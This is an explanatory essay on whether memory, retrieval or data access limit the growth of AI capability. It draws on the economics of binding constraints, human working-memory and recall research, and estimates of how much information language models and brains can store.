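# Memory, Retrieval and Data Access as Limits on the Growth of AI Capability

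## What it means for memory, retrieval or data to limit AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve when developers put more computing power, training data and research effort into them. Their progress also depends on how well they retain what they learn and retrieve it when needed. Researchers disagree about which of these factors limits progress most. People hold few ideas in mind at once, forget much of what they learn and often cannot recall the rest, whereas a computer stores text exactly and copies it easily. Some writers infer from this contrast that machine intelligence can grow far faster than human knowledge has. Others reply that AI has similar limits, because today's systems mostly do not retain what they learn on the job, cannot always produce facts they have stored, and have little to learn from for most kinds of work. Still others think the main limit is computing power.

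The answer affects how fast AI might advance once AI systems do the research that improves them. At the AI developer Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI systems did on their own, with people overseeing it only in broad terms, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Forecasters call the period between AI that matches human researchers and AI that far exceeds them *takeoff*, and much of their disagreement is about how long it would last. Chan and colleagues define an *intelligence explosion* as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. A *software intelligence explosion* is one driven by better algorithms, code and data alone, with a roughly fixed stock of chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson,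 Hadshar and MacAskill, treats this software feedback loop as the classic scenario. It could be fast because a company can use an improved model for the next round of research almost at once, while new hardware usually takes years.

How much automated research can help therefore depends on the kind of limit. If progress depends on something researchers can develop inside a data centre, such as a better learning method, automated research might remove the limit quickly. Extra research effort helps much less if progress depends on chips, or on records of how people do jobs in the physical world.

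### A test for a binding constraint

An input can be scarce and expensive without limiting growth. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) proposes ranking the obstacles to a country's economic growth by how much growth would increase if each were eased. In one of its examples, a country may tax foreign borrowing very heavily, but abolishing the tax could do almost nothing for growth if the main obstacle is that firms have little demand for investment.

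We can apply the same test to AI by increasing one input, holding the others fixed, and seeing how much progress changes. An input is a *binding constraint* if more of it would raise progress the most, while more of the others would add little. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the economists' measure of this, *elasticity*, which is the percentage change in an output that follows a 1% change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. If the elasticity were near one for data and near zero for every other input, data would be the binding constraint.

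How much a shortage of one input limits progress depends on whether other inputs can replace it. Suppose a developer has 100 units of *compute* (arithmetic operations for training, running or experimenting with models) and 25 units of data. Every unit of progress needs one unit of compute and one of data, and neither can replace the other. Progress then equals the scarcer input, 25. Doubling the data would double progress to 50, while doubling the compute would add nothing, so data is the only limit. With only 20 units of compute, progress would be 20, and doubling the data would add nothing, even though the developer has no more data than before.

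Now let the inputs partly replace each other, as they would if a developer could spend compute on generating extra training text or on squeezing more out of each document. Economists often describe such cases with a formula that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies to AI research. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.) With compute K, data D and equal weights on the two, it reads:

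progress = (½K^ρ + ½D^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can substitute for the other. At ρ = 1 the inputs are perfect substitutes, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity, output approaches the amount of the scarcer input. Each case in the table starts with 100 units of compute and 25 of data.

| Can the inputs replace each other? | Progress at the start | With data doubled | With compute doubled |
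|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 25 | 50 (+100%) | 25 (no change) |
| Partly (ρ = −0.2) | 48 | 70 (+47%) | 64 (+33%) |
| Easily (ρ = 0.5) | 56 | 73 (+30%) | 92 (+63%) |

Data is four times scarcer than compute in every row, but it is the binding constraint only in the top row. In the middle row, data is the better purchase, though more compute still helps a good deal. In the bottom row, the developer should buy more compute, even though it is already the more plentiful of the two.

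When ρ is below zero, there is also a ceiling on how much one input can raise output by itself. If two inputs start in balance and one stays fixed, unlimited growth in the other can at most double output at ρ = −1 and multiply it about 32-fold at ρ = −0.2. At ρ = 0 there is no ceiling. Forethought gives a range of −1.2 to −0.15 for estimates from the wider economy, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times the starting output. An input can therefore have little effect on growth for a long time and then limit it once the other inputs have grown.

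Nobody has established the value of ρ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how far research labour can replace compute, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. The two were substitutes in one version of their model, but complements, each worth little without the other, in a version that accounted for the growing size of state-of-the-art AI models.

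Many arguments about bottlenecks assume an answer to this question without stating it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares a mind to an engine that its weakest components hold back, which is close to the view in the top row of the table. Forethought contrasts this "weakest link" picture with a "strongest link" one, in which several separate routes lead to better AI and only one has to work, so a shortage that blocks one route matters little.

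The same arithmetic gives a condition for takeoff. In the basic model of Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms affect the search for further improvements in two ways. Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find; call that elasticity a. Better algorithms also make AI systems more capable (elasticity b), and more capable systems do more research (elasticity c). Progress accelerates with no growth in staff or chips if

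a + b × c > 1

and gradually loses speed if the sum is below one. A shortage of compute, data or human judgement enters as a fall in b or c. In September 2026 the same economists put the threshold at 15% more research productivity for each one-point rise in an index of AI capability. Their rough estimate of the actual figure since the arrival of coding agents was 9%, and they thought it was increasing.

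### How developers train and use a language model

Most of the dispute concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its *weights* (also called parameters), numbers that are set during training and store what the model has learned. It reads and writes text in *tokens*, each about three quarters of an English word.

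Developers first collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out poor material. In the next stage, *pretraining*, the model receives a passage and predicts the next token, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the weights come to hold grammar, facts and many reusable skills. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

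In a second stage, post-training, developers may continue training the model on chosen examples, such as an expert's worked solutions. They also use *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores can come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. With an automatic check, nobody has to supply an example answer, so "data" at this stage largely means tasks and reliable ways to grade them.

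The finished model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. The request, any attached documents and the model's own output so far sit in the *context window*, the text a model can attend to at one time. A model can pick up a new task from material in the window, which researchers call *in-context learning*, but the window's contents disappear when the session ends unless software saves them elsewhere. A model capable of *continual learning* would make lasting improvements from experience after release without losing earlier skills. Developers also add software that lets models search the web, run code and keep files, and they let models work through intermediate steps before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from compute at the time of use, and less from larger models alone.

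### The senses of memory, retrieval and data

*Memory* can mean any place where a model stores information. A survey of the field, *AI Meets Brain* (2025), distinguishes between the weights, the context window and external stores, such as a file of notes or a database. They differ in how long they last and how easily anyone can correct them. A person can read and edit notes, whereas knowledge in the weights is spread across many numbers. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) also describes an intermediate option, which is to add small sets of weights that hold new knowledge and leave the original model unchanged. *Learning to Remember* (2026) explains that changes to weights can last from one session to the next, while the temporary results that a model computes from the text in its context window generally do not. Engineers also use the word for memory chips, whose supply is part of the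 question of computing power.

The test above is hard to apply when these kinds of memory can partly replace one another. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that developers use very long context windows to make up for the lack of lasting storage. They consider this inefficient and expect it to fail on tasks that build up context over days or weeks. If they are right, the lack of lasting storage could limit AI. But a model might lose little by keeping its weights fixed after release if notes and longer windows turn out to be enough.

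*Retrieval* covers three operations that fail for different reasons: producing a fact from the model's weights, finding a passage in a long context window, and searching an external store for the right document. For the first, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separate *encoding*, having a fact stored, from *recall*, being able to produce it when asked. They count a fact as encoded if the model can complete it in a passage like the one it probably saw in training. Recall has to work across different wordings and in both directions. A model may correctly answer that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which band played its first gig there. A missing fact calls for a larger model or broader training data, while a fact that is stored but can't be recalled calls for changes after pretraining.

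*Data* can run short in quantity, quality or coverage, according to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). A shortage of *quantity* means that developers have too little of a kind of data they already hold, such as encyclopaedia articles or coding tasks of a given difficulty. A shortage of *quality* means that the data shows the right skill at too low a standard, as when a developer has ordinary solutions to hard mathematics problems but needs expert ones. A shortage of *coverage* means that the data does not show the skill at all. For example, finished spreadsheets are plentiful, but they do not record the steps an analyst took to build them.

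Data may also exist but be unavailable. Companies guard records that give them an edge over competitors, and the law restricts some uses of customers' information. Better filtering or a larger crawl of the web would not solve this access problem.

### When a limit might bind

Whether memory, retrieval or data limits AI can change with time, and people who seem to disagree are sometimes talking about different periods. Forethought separates three periods. In the first, which is the present, developers are still scaling up models and methods that people largely designed, and a limit would delay the point at which AI matches human researchers. In the second, AI systems carry out AI research themselves, and a limit would slow or prevent a software intelligence explosion. In the third, AI spreads through the economy, where it has to learn thousands of specific jobs.

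How much an input limits AI can change greatly from one period to another. AI companies can watch their own research staff at work and test a change to a training program by running it, but they can't observe hospital wards or factory floors in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues make a related distinction between narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which raise output in the wider economy. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate while a lack of data holds back broad ones.

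### The main positions

- Machines can store knowledge exactly and copy it freely, so on one view their intelligence can grow much faster than human knowledge has.
- Hendrycks and colleagues call the lack of long-term memory storage "perhaps the most significant bottleneck" on the way to human-level AI.
- Calderon and colleagues hold that recall, and no longer encoding, is what chiefly limits the factual accuracy of the leading models.
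- Several works that Cunningham and colleagues cite argue that a lack of high-quality data could hold back the growth of capabilities.
- A newsletter essay from the research group Epoch AI leans towards computing power as a strong limit, on the ground that much past progress in software may have depended on ever larger training runs.
- Forethought expects shortages of data to slow a software intelligence explosion without stopping it from accelerating.

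## How human memory and recall limit the growth of knowledge

The argument that exact storage could let machine intelligence outgrow human knowledge starts from the claim that memory slows people down. The reasoning is that people hold few ideas in mind at once and recall them unreliably, so they have to learn a subject slowly, piece by piece, before they can reason about it. Nobody inherits a parent's knowledge, so each generation has to learn the subject again, and there is more of it each time. On this view, a growing share of human effort goes into getting back to where earlier researchers stopped. Psychologists have good measurements of the limits on individual memory and learning, but the claims about whole societies are much harder to establish.

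### A few ideas at a time, and slowly

*Working memory*, also called short-term memory, is the small amount of information a person can keep active while thinking. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its size at about seven items. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2000) argues that Miller meant the number largely as a rhetorical device, and that the real limit is three to five *chunks*, averaging about four.

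A chunk is a group of concepts with strong links to each other in long-term memory and much weaker links to anything else the person has in mind. The letters "fbicbsibmirs" are twelve items to most people, but someone who spots FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS can repeat all twelve by remembering only four chunks. To find the underlying limit, experimenters therefore have to stop people from grouping items. They may show a large array too briefly to organise, or have people repeat a single word aloud to prevent silent rehearsal of the list. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes one such experiment, in which people recalled about three chunks whether each chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair of words.

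Cowan lists seven rival views. One is that short-term memories fade with time and have no fixed number, and another is that every task has its own limit. The span varies with the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives figures of around eight digits, six concrete words, four or five colours, and one or two shaded cubes. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* finds growing agreement that attention is the scarce resource, but not on how to define or measure it. The exact number matters little for the argument about knowledge, because every estimate is small and people always get round the limit by building bigger chunks, which takes prior learning. An expert can think about more at once because years of study have packed more into each chunk.

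Thinking also seems to be slow. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A fast typist types two words a second, or about ten characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so typing carries about 10 bits a second. Speech is only slightly faster, so the low rate is not mainly due to slow fingers.

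Tests of perception and memory give similar results. A record-holder who solved a Rubik's cube blindfolded had studied it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in about 12 bits a second. The record for memorising binary digits in five minutes is 1,467, or about 5 bits a second, and a champion who memorised a shuffled deck of cards in under 13 seconds took in 18 bits a second. Zheng and Meister's figures are higher for reading, at 28 to 45 bits a second, and object recognition, at 30 to 50. All these rates are tiny next to the roughly one billion bits a second that the senses gather. People also appear to pursue one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another, although a player who could examine them all at once would have a great advantage.

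*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the estimated rate of human information processing counts only differences that change the outcome of a task, so pressing a key slightly harder adds nothing. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that unconscious processes such as walking could run at much higher rates, according to the university's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025). A low bit rate is also compatible with deep thinking. A mathematician who picks the most promising of 1,000 approaches has produced only about ten bits, however much thought went into the choice. The estimate is therefore better evidence that people take in and express information slowly than that they reason slowly.

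People cannot easily overcome these limits by evolving larger brains. *The Physical Limits to Genius*, in Scientific American, explains that a bigger brain needs longer connections, which delay signals. Doubling a connection's width speeds up its signals by only about 40% but doubles its energy use, and the brain already consumes a fifth of the energy the body uses at rest. Thinner connections would save space, but below about 150 to 200 nanometres, random noise makes them fire by accident.

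### Knowledge that is stored but out of reach

People often fail to recall something they know. The classic demonstration is Tulving and Pearlstone's (1966) *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, which tested 929 high-school students in the Toronto area. The students heard a list of 12, 24 or 48 words, with a category name before each word or group of words, such as "crimes" before "treason" and "theft". They then wrote down the words they remembered, half of each class on answer sheets that showed the category names and half on sheets with only numbered lines.

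The category names helped most when the list was longest, at 48 words, and had one word per category. They raised average recall by 19.8 words (126%), from about 16 to about 36. Both groups had heard the same list under the same conditions, so the students without cues must have stored many words that they could not recall. These students also remembered more when they received the category names in a second test. Guessing explains little of the improvement. For a list on which the cues helped much less, Tulving and Pearlstone calculated that guessing would add about 0.16 words, less than a tenth of the actual difference. Sixty years later, Calderon and colleagues drew the same distinction between stored and reachable facts for language models.

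Recognition tests suggest that people store a great deal. Standing (1973), in *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, showed five students 10,000 photographs over five days, for five seconds each. The students then saw 160 pairs of pictures, one old and one new, and picked the wrong one as old in about 27 pairs. After correcting for guesses, Standing estimated that they had retained about 6,600 pictures. In smaller tests, people retained about 770 of 1,000 ordinary pictures and 615 of 1,000 words. The percentage fell slowly as the sets grew, but the number retained kept rising, with no sign of a ceiling. However, a faint memory is enough to pick the familiar picture from a pair, so the students may not have stored 6,600 pictures in any detail.

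Knowing more about something can also slow recall. Anderson (1983), in *Retrieval of Information from Long-Term Memory*, had people learn 26 sentences such as "A lawyer is in the park" until they could recall them perfectly. When they then judged whether they had studied a given sentence, their average time to recognise one rose from 1.17 seconds if they knew one fact about the location to 1.25 seconds if they knew three. Anderson explains this *fan effect* by proposing that thinking of a concept activates the facts connected to it, and that each fact receives less activation when there are more of them. The effect also applies to knowledge from outside the laboratory, since learning made-up facts about famous people slowed the recognition of true ones.

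Anderson found that practice shrinks the fan effect, the delay in recalling a fact that comes from knowing other facts about the same subject. People also took 2.16 seconds to confirm that Ted Kennedy was a senator, but 2.50 seconds for the less familiar Birch Bayh. These results count against the idea that experts should be the slowest to recall facts about their own subject. The fan effect therefore gives only weak support to the claim that knowing more slows recall, and the delay is only a fraction of a second. Tulving and Pearlstone's result looks more serious for research. A biologist may know two facts that together would solve a problem, yet never recall both at once because nothing about the problem prompts the second one.

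### How much a lifetime holds

Estimates of the total capacity of human memory differ by a factor of several hundred thousand, depending on whether researchers test people or count brain connections.

*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes how the psychologist Thomas Landauer used behavioural experiments to estimate how much people remember. Landauer gathered experiments in which people had read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. After delays of minutes to days, they took true-or-false or multiple-choice tests on which even a vague memory would help. In many of the experiments, people who had never met the material took the same test, and the difference between the two groups' scores showed how much the first had learned. Landauer converted the results to bits and divided by the study time. He found that people retained about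 two bits per second of study for every kind of material. Over a lifetime this adds up to a little more than a billion bits, or a few hundred megabytes. Merkle considers the figure accurate only to within a factor of ten or so.

The other method counts synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals. Zheng and Meister multiply roughly 10^14 synapses by 5 bits each, which gives about 50 terabytes. The 5-bit figure comes from *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015), in which Bartol, Bromer and colleagues examined rat brain tissue under an electron microscope. They looked for places where one nerve fibre had made two or more synapses with the same branch of another cell. These synapses had the same history of signals, so any difference in size between them indicates how precisely the brain can set a synapse's strength.

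| Estimate | What it counts | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer's behavioural figure | What people can show they have retained, over a lifetime | about 10^9 |
| Zheng and Meister's limit on intake | What a person would take in at 10 bits a second, day and night, for 100 years | about 3 × 10^10 |
| Synapse count | Every distinguishable setting of every synapse | about 5 × 10^14 |

The estimates differ so much because they measure different things. The synapse count treats every combination of settings as possible and useful, although a brain may spread one memory over many synapses. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* adds that an ideal observer with direct access to every synapse could read out the theoretical maximum, whereas a living network has to retrieve memories through the activity of its own neurons. Landauer's figure is too low because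 it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. He distinguished what people remember from what their brains can do in the title of his 1988 follow-up paper, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

Zheng and Meister doubt that experience people never consciously notice adds much to what the brain stores. In a well-known experiment, scientists raised kittens among vertical stripes, and the animals' visual systems adapted. Zheng and Meister calculate that the kittens learned only about two bits about the world. Even after allowing generously for what the genes specify, they conclude that the brain has about 10,000 times more storage capacity than it needs.

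On either estimate, people do not run out of storage space. They are limited more by how fast they can learn and how reliably they can recall what they have learned. At one bit per character, a 100,000-word book contains about 500,000 bits, and at Landauer's rate a reader would need about 70 hours to retain all of it. Most readers want a book's ideas rather than its exact wording, so useful learning can go faster than this, though it is still far slower than copying a file.

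### From one mind to a society

Writing lets a society keep far more knowledge than any one member has, but each new researcher still has to learn enough of it to add something. The economist Benjamin Jones called this the *burden of knowledge*. If a field keeps growing while people learn no faster, newcomers can study for longer, which delays their first contribution, or cover a smaller part of the field, which means that projects spanning several parts need more people. Jones found all three effects in records of US inventors, who were making their first inventions later in life, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams.

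Each of these trends could slow progress. Researchers have fewer productive years, and team members spend time explaining things to each other. A connection between two facts is easier to miss when no single person knows both.

A given amount of research now yields less progress than it once did. The philosopher David Thorstad gives several examples in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, the number of new drugs that US regulators approved per billion dollars of research fell from over forty to less than one, after adjusting for inflation. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, but growth in crop yields per acre dropped by 15%.

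The best-known figure comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, or by half about every ten years. Moore's law, the doubling of computer hardware capacity about every two years, continued to hold only because the industry put in far more labour and capital.

Thorstad offers another explanation for the slowdown in research, which is that researchers find the easy ideas first. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back. The angler quickly catches the fish near the surface, and those that remain are deeper and harder to catch. On this account, research would slow even if researchers forgot nothing, so these findings alone don't show that the limits of human memory caused the slowdown.

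### Full minds or harder problems

A rough calculation suggests that longer training by itself explains little of the eighteen-fold fall in research productivity. If researchers retire at 65, starting at 30 instead of 25 takes away five of their forty productive years, or an eighth. Even starting at 45 would only halve their productive years. Measures of research productivity also mostly count people who are already doing research, so extra years of study barely affect them. If the burden of knowledge accounts for much of the fall, it must do so mainly through narrower expertise and the difficulty of working in teams.

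Some of the fall may have little to do with memory or a shortage of easy ideas. Drug developers, for example, have to pay for clinical trials, and a scientist with perfect recall would still have to wait for the results.

Jones's trends are not conclusive evidence of a limit on memory, because harder problems by themselves could produce two of them. If the remaining inventions are more difficult, a first invention takes longer and a project needs more people. Narrower specialisation is better evidence for the burden of knowledge, since difficulty alone gives researchers less reason to stay within a smaller area. Comparing old fields with new ones does little to separate the two explanations. A new field has less to learn and plenty of easy ideas, so both predict fast progress there.

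A better test would look at what happens when a much better textbook or reference database makes a mature field easier to learn without changing which ideas are left to find. If memory was the limit, newcomers should start contributing sooner, teams should shrink and productivity should recover. If the field has instead run out of easy ideas, productivity should stay low. Another test would compare mature fields in which newcomers need little background with fields that have an enormous literature. If productivity has fallen as steeply in both, memory is probably not the main cause.

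AI could test whether human memory has been holding research back. If it has, a system that reasons about as well as a specialist but has the whole literature at hand should make many discoveries by combining known results. It would also matter whether the discoveries kept coming. Thorstad accepts that artificial researchers may have better memories and learn faster, but says the claim about productivity concerns how much a fixed amount of research yields. A machine with perfect memory could therefore contribute a great deal of research, and each step could still be harder than the one before.

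The two explanations can also work together. Once the simple ideas have been found, many of the rest may depend on combining more earlier results, which makes memory matter more. Better memory would let researchers find some of the harder ideas, but not those that need a new instrument or a long experiment.

The measurements show that people learn slowly and recall unreliably. Slow learning and unreliable recall could plausibly contribute to falling productivity, but that link is a guess, and the evidence doesn't establish that memory is the binding constraint on human research.

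### Whether forgetting helps

Forgetting and a small working memory may also help people generalize. Someone who can hold only four chunks in mind has to group details under more general ideas, and someone who forgets the details of a hundred cases may still remember what the cases had in common. If so, a perfect memory might make a person more knowledgeable but worse at dealing with new situations.

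Computer simulations have tested part of this idea. In 1993 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small neural network on sentences from an artificial language. The network failed to learn the grammar when it had its full memory from the start, but succeeded when Elman restricted its memory at first and gradually extended it. Douglas Rohde and David Plaut later trained similar networks and found no advantage in restricting memory at first, so Elman's result is weak evidence for claims about people.

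*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a speculative essay, contrasts language models, which can memorise whole pages after training on them once yet make baffling mistakes, with people, who forget most of what they read but generalise more robustly. It mentions an argument from rodent studies that forgetting keeps decisions flexible, much as some machine-learning techniques stop a network from fitting its training examples too closely. It also describes people with extraordinary memories who seemed to have trouble with creativity or generalisation, such as the Russian mnemonist Solomon Shereshevsky. These are anecdotes, and another of the essay's examples, John von Neumann, made major contributions to mathematics, physics and computing.

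The same essay gives reasons for doubt. Larger and better language models memorise more than weaker ones, so memorising does not seem to prevent generalisation in machines. In people, better memorisation through spaced repetition, in which learners review material at intervals, appears to improve understanding without the drawbacks in the anecdotes. This evidence is more informative than a few unusual lives because it concerns ordinary learners, and it suggests that most people would gain from forgetting less.

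## Whether machines escape the limits of human memory

If most people would gain from forgetting less, a mind that stored everything exactly might gain a great deal. Several writers argued this before today's language models existed. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes human civilisation as a very inefficient thinker. People share ideas through speech, so each listener has to rebuild them, and scientists spend years learning what others already know. He contrasts this with "Xeroxing another copy of Einstein". Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, surveys the advantages available to any mind that runs on a computer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten such advantages in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and AI Impacts reprinted the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.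 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, applies the argument to real chatbots in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023). He holds that they can learn thousands of times more than any one person because many copies learn at once.

### Which advantages exist today

Exact storage is the most familiar of these advantages, and an AI system that keeps notes or searches a database already has it. The model's weights, like a person's memory, can hold little of the exact wording of what went into them. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes of text. At the storage rate they measured, its weights could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly a two-thousandth as much. Even if compression shrank the text tenfold, almost none of the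 exact wording would fit.

Bostrom also expected digital minds to have larger working memories, which might let them grasp intuitively what people can only work out step by step. Sotala suggested that extra parallel computing power could have a similar effect by letting a mind pursue more trains of thought and weigh more considerations at once. Current models have part of this advantage, since their context windows can hold whole books, while a person's working memory holds about four chunks. But the two capacities are not directly comparable, because one chunk can stand for years of learning, and a model may overlook or misuse much of what is in its window.

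Current systems can copy a trained mind almost in full. Sotala notes that a person needs two or three decades of upbringing and education before doing productive work, and puts the cost of raising an American child at $216,000 to $252,000 over the first 18 years. A developer who has already trained a model needs only chips to run another copy.

Yudkowsky illustrates the value of copying with a chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet in 1999 against a "World Team", which chose its moves by a vote of about 5,000 people at a time. Kasparov won after 62 moves. The team played far better than its best individual members, but those members could not copy their skill into the others. Yudkowsky concedes that Kasparov was reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the example.

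Copies of a model also share its mistakes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on about 1,300 factual questions, many of them obscure. Models from different companies almost never invented the same wrong answer to the most obscure questions, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which appear to share their weights, gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the rare-fact questions that both got wrong. A thousand copies can work on a thousand problems at once, but they can't check one another's facts as well as a thousand people with different educations could.

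Hinton mainly emphasizes shared learning. Identical copies of a model can each study different data, calculate how to change their weights, and then all adopt the average change. In an interview quoted on CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections would exchange about a trillion bits each time. At the 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister estimate for human behaviour, a person would need more than 3,000 years to communicate that much. However, a trillion bits is the size of the message, and the copies may have learned much less than that from their data.

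Developers already use this method during training, when they spread the work over many chips and combine the results. They normally stop when they release the model, because its weights then stay fixed. Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program synchronising periodically, so that each one knew everything any of them had learned in the past hour. Today's chatbots don't do this. A company can train a later model on records of their work, which takes much longer, or let the copies read each other's notes. Notes are text, so each copy has to interpret them afresh, much as human colleagues do.

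Machines must also be compatible to share what they have learned. Bostrom warned that two machine intelligences could swap memories directly only if they stored them in the same format. Averaging weights has the same limitation, since a given weight in one company's model has no counterpart in another's. Sotala hoped that minds could package a skill as a module and hand it to others. Developers can now train small sets of added weights that are somewhat like these modules, but each set works only with the model it was made for.

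The last advantage Bostrom points out is that a copied program, unlike a newborn child, starts with everything the original knew. This holds for copies of one model, but less clearly from one version to the next. Li looked for signs of inheritance by checking whether versions shared wrong answers. At each step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the two versions gave the same wrong answer to fewer than 10% of the obscure questions both missed, which looks more like fresh training than an update. Google's smaller Gemini models showed the same pattern, whereas DeepSeek's V3 series and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to build on their predecessors. Some of these comparisons rest on fewer than ten questions, and they can't distinguish a completely new model from a heavily altered old one.

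Developers therefore seem to train many new generations of models from scratch. But they keep the data and the training code, and a single training run of weeks or months is enough for every copy of a model.

### How much a model's weights can hold

Morris and colleagues measured how much information a model's weights can hold by giving models data they could only memorise. They generated random sequences of 64 tokens, picking each token from a set of 2,048. Each token holds 11 bits, so a sequence contains 704 bits, and no general skill helps to predict it. They trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on collections of these sequences.

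A model that has learned a sequence gives a high probability to the correct tokens. The higher the probability, the fewer extra bits anyone with access to the model would need to write the sequence down. For a collection of N sequences, the amount memorised is the number of bits saved:

bits memorised = 704 × N − bits still needed with the model's help

As the collections grew, this quantity rose and then levelled off at a ceiling roughly proportional to the model's size, about 3.6 bits per parameter. These models used 16 bits to represent each parameter, so less than a quarter of the space held recoverable data. Using 32 bits instead raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

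Other experiments gave lower figures. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after a model has trained on each fact 1,000 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the approach of Morris and colleagues, using random labels, and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. The table applies each figure to a trillion-parameter model and compares the results with two estimates for people. Landauer estimated that a person retains about a billion bits over a lifetime, while counting synapse settings gives about 500 trillion.

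| Source of the figure | Bits per parameter | Total for a trillion parameters | Multiple of Landauer's estimate | Share of the synapse count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 3.6 trillion bits | 3,600 | 1/140 |
| *Physics of Language Models* | 2 | 2 trillion bits | 2,000 | 1/250 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.8 | 0.8 trillion bits | 800 | 1/625 |

The choice of human estimate matters far more than the choice of experiment. Landauer's figure is the closer match, because he also measured what learners could show they had retained. But he estimated what people take in over a lifetime at their usual slow pace, whereas Morris and colleagues trained their models until they could store no more. A person who could learn faster might retain much more than a billion bits.

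Applying the 3.6-bit figure to a trillion parameters also assumes that it holds for models 50,000 times larger than the largest one in the experiment. The figure may be too low, because training does not always find the best weights. It also leaves out the general patterns a model learns, such as grammar or how to add, because the experiment's random sequences contain none.

The experiments on ordinary text bear on the earlier question of whether forgetting helps people to generalise. The models first memorised individual passages, and began to get better at predicting unseen text only once the collection exceeded their capacity. Morris and colleagues mention the possible explanation that a full model has to save space by storing what its examples have in common. If so, some shortage of memory helps machines too, and developers can create it by adding data, without shrinking the model.

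Most leading companies do not publish the size of their models, so Li estimated it from the models' scores on questions about obscure facts. In 93 models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. From this relationship, Li estimates that GPT-5.5 Pro has about 5.3 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.7 to 17 trillion. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the central estimate gives 19 trillion bits, and even the top of the range gives about an eighth of the synapse count.

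A model can store more without slowing down in proportion, whereas a brain has no comparably easy way to grow. Many developers use a *mixture-of-experts* design, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. *Physics of Language Models* found that such models used 8.8% of their parameters at a time, yet their storage capacity fell only by a factor of 1.3.

In an interview with Scott Pelley that Digital Scholarship quotes, Hinton says that the biggest chatbots have about a trillion connections and the brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbot "knows far more than you do". He infers that the chatbot has a much better way of getting knowledge into its connections. That doesn't follow from the numbers of connections alone, because the chatbot was also trained on far more text than any person has read. At 250 words a minute without a break, a person would need about 85,000 years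 to read 15 trillion tokens.

### Whether writing already freed people from these limits

Some critics accept that machines have better memories but doubt that this matters much, because people overcame the limits of their own memories long ago. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell responds to a version of this view from François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC reasoning tests. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a mind turns experience into general models, and thinks people are already close to the best possible efficiency. He expects machines to have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but considers these "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools". A researcher with a library and a search engine, for example, does not need to remember every paper.

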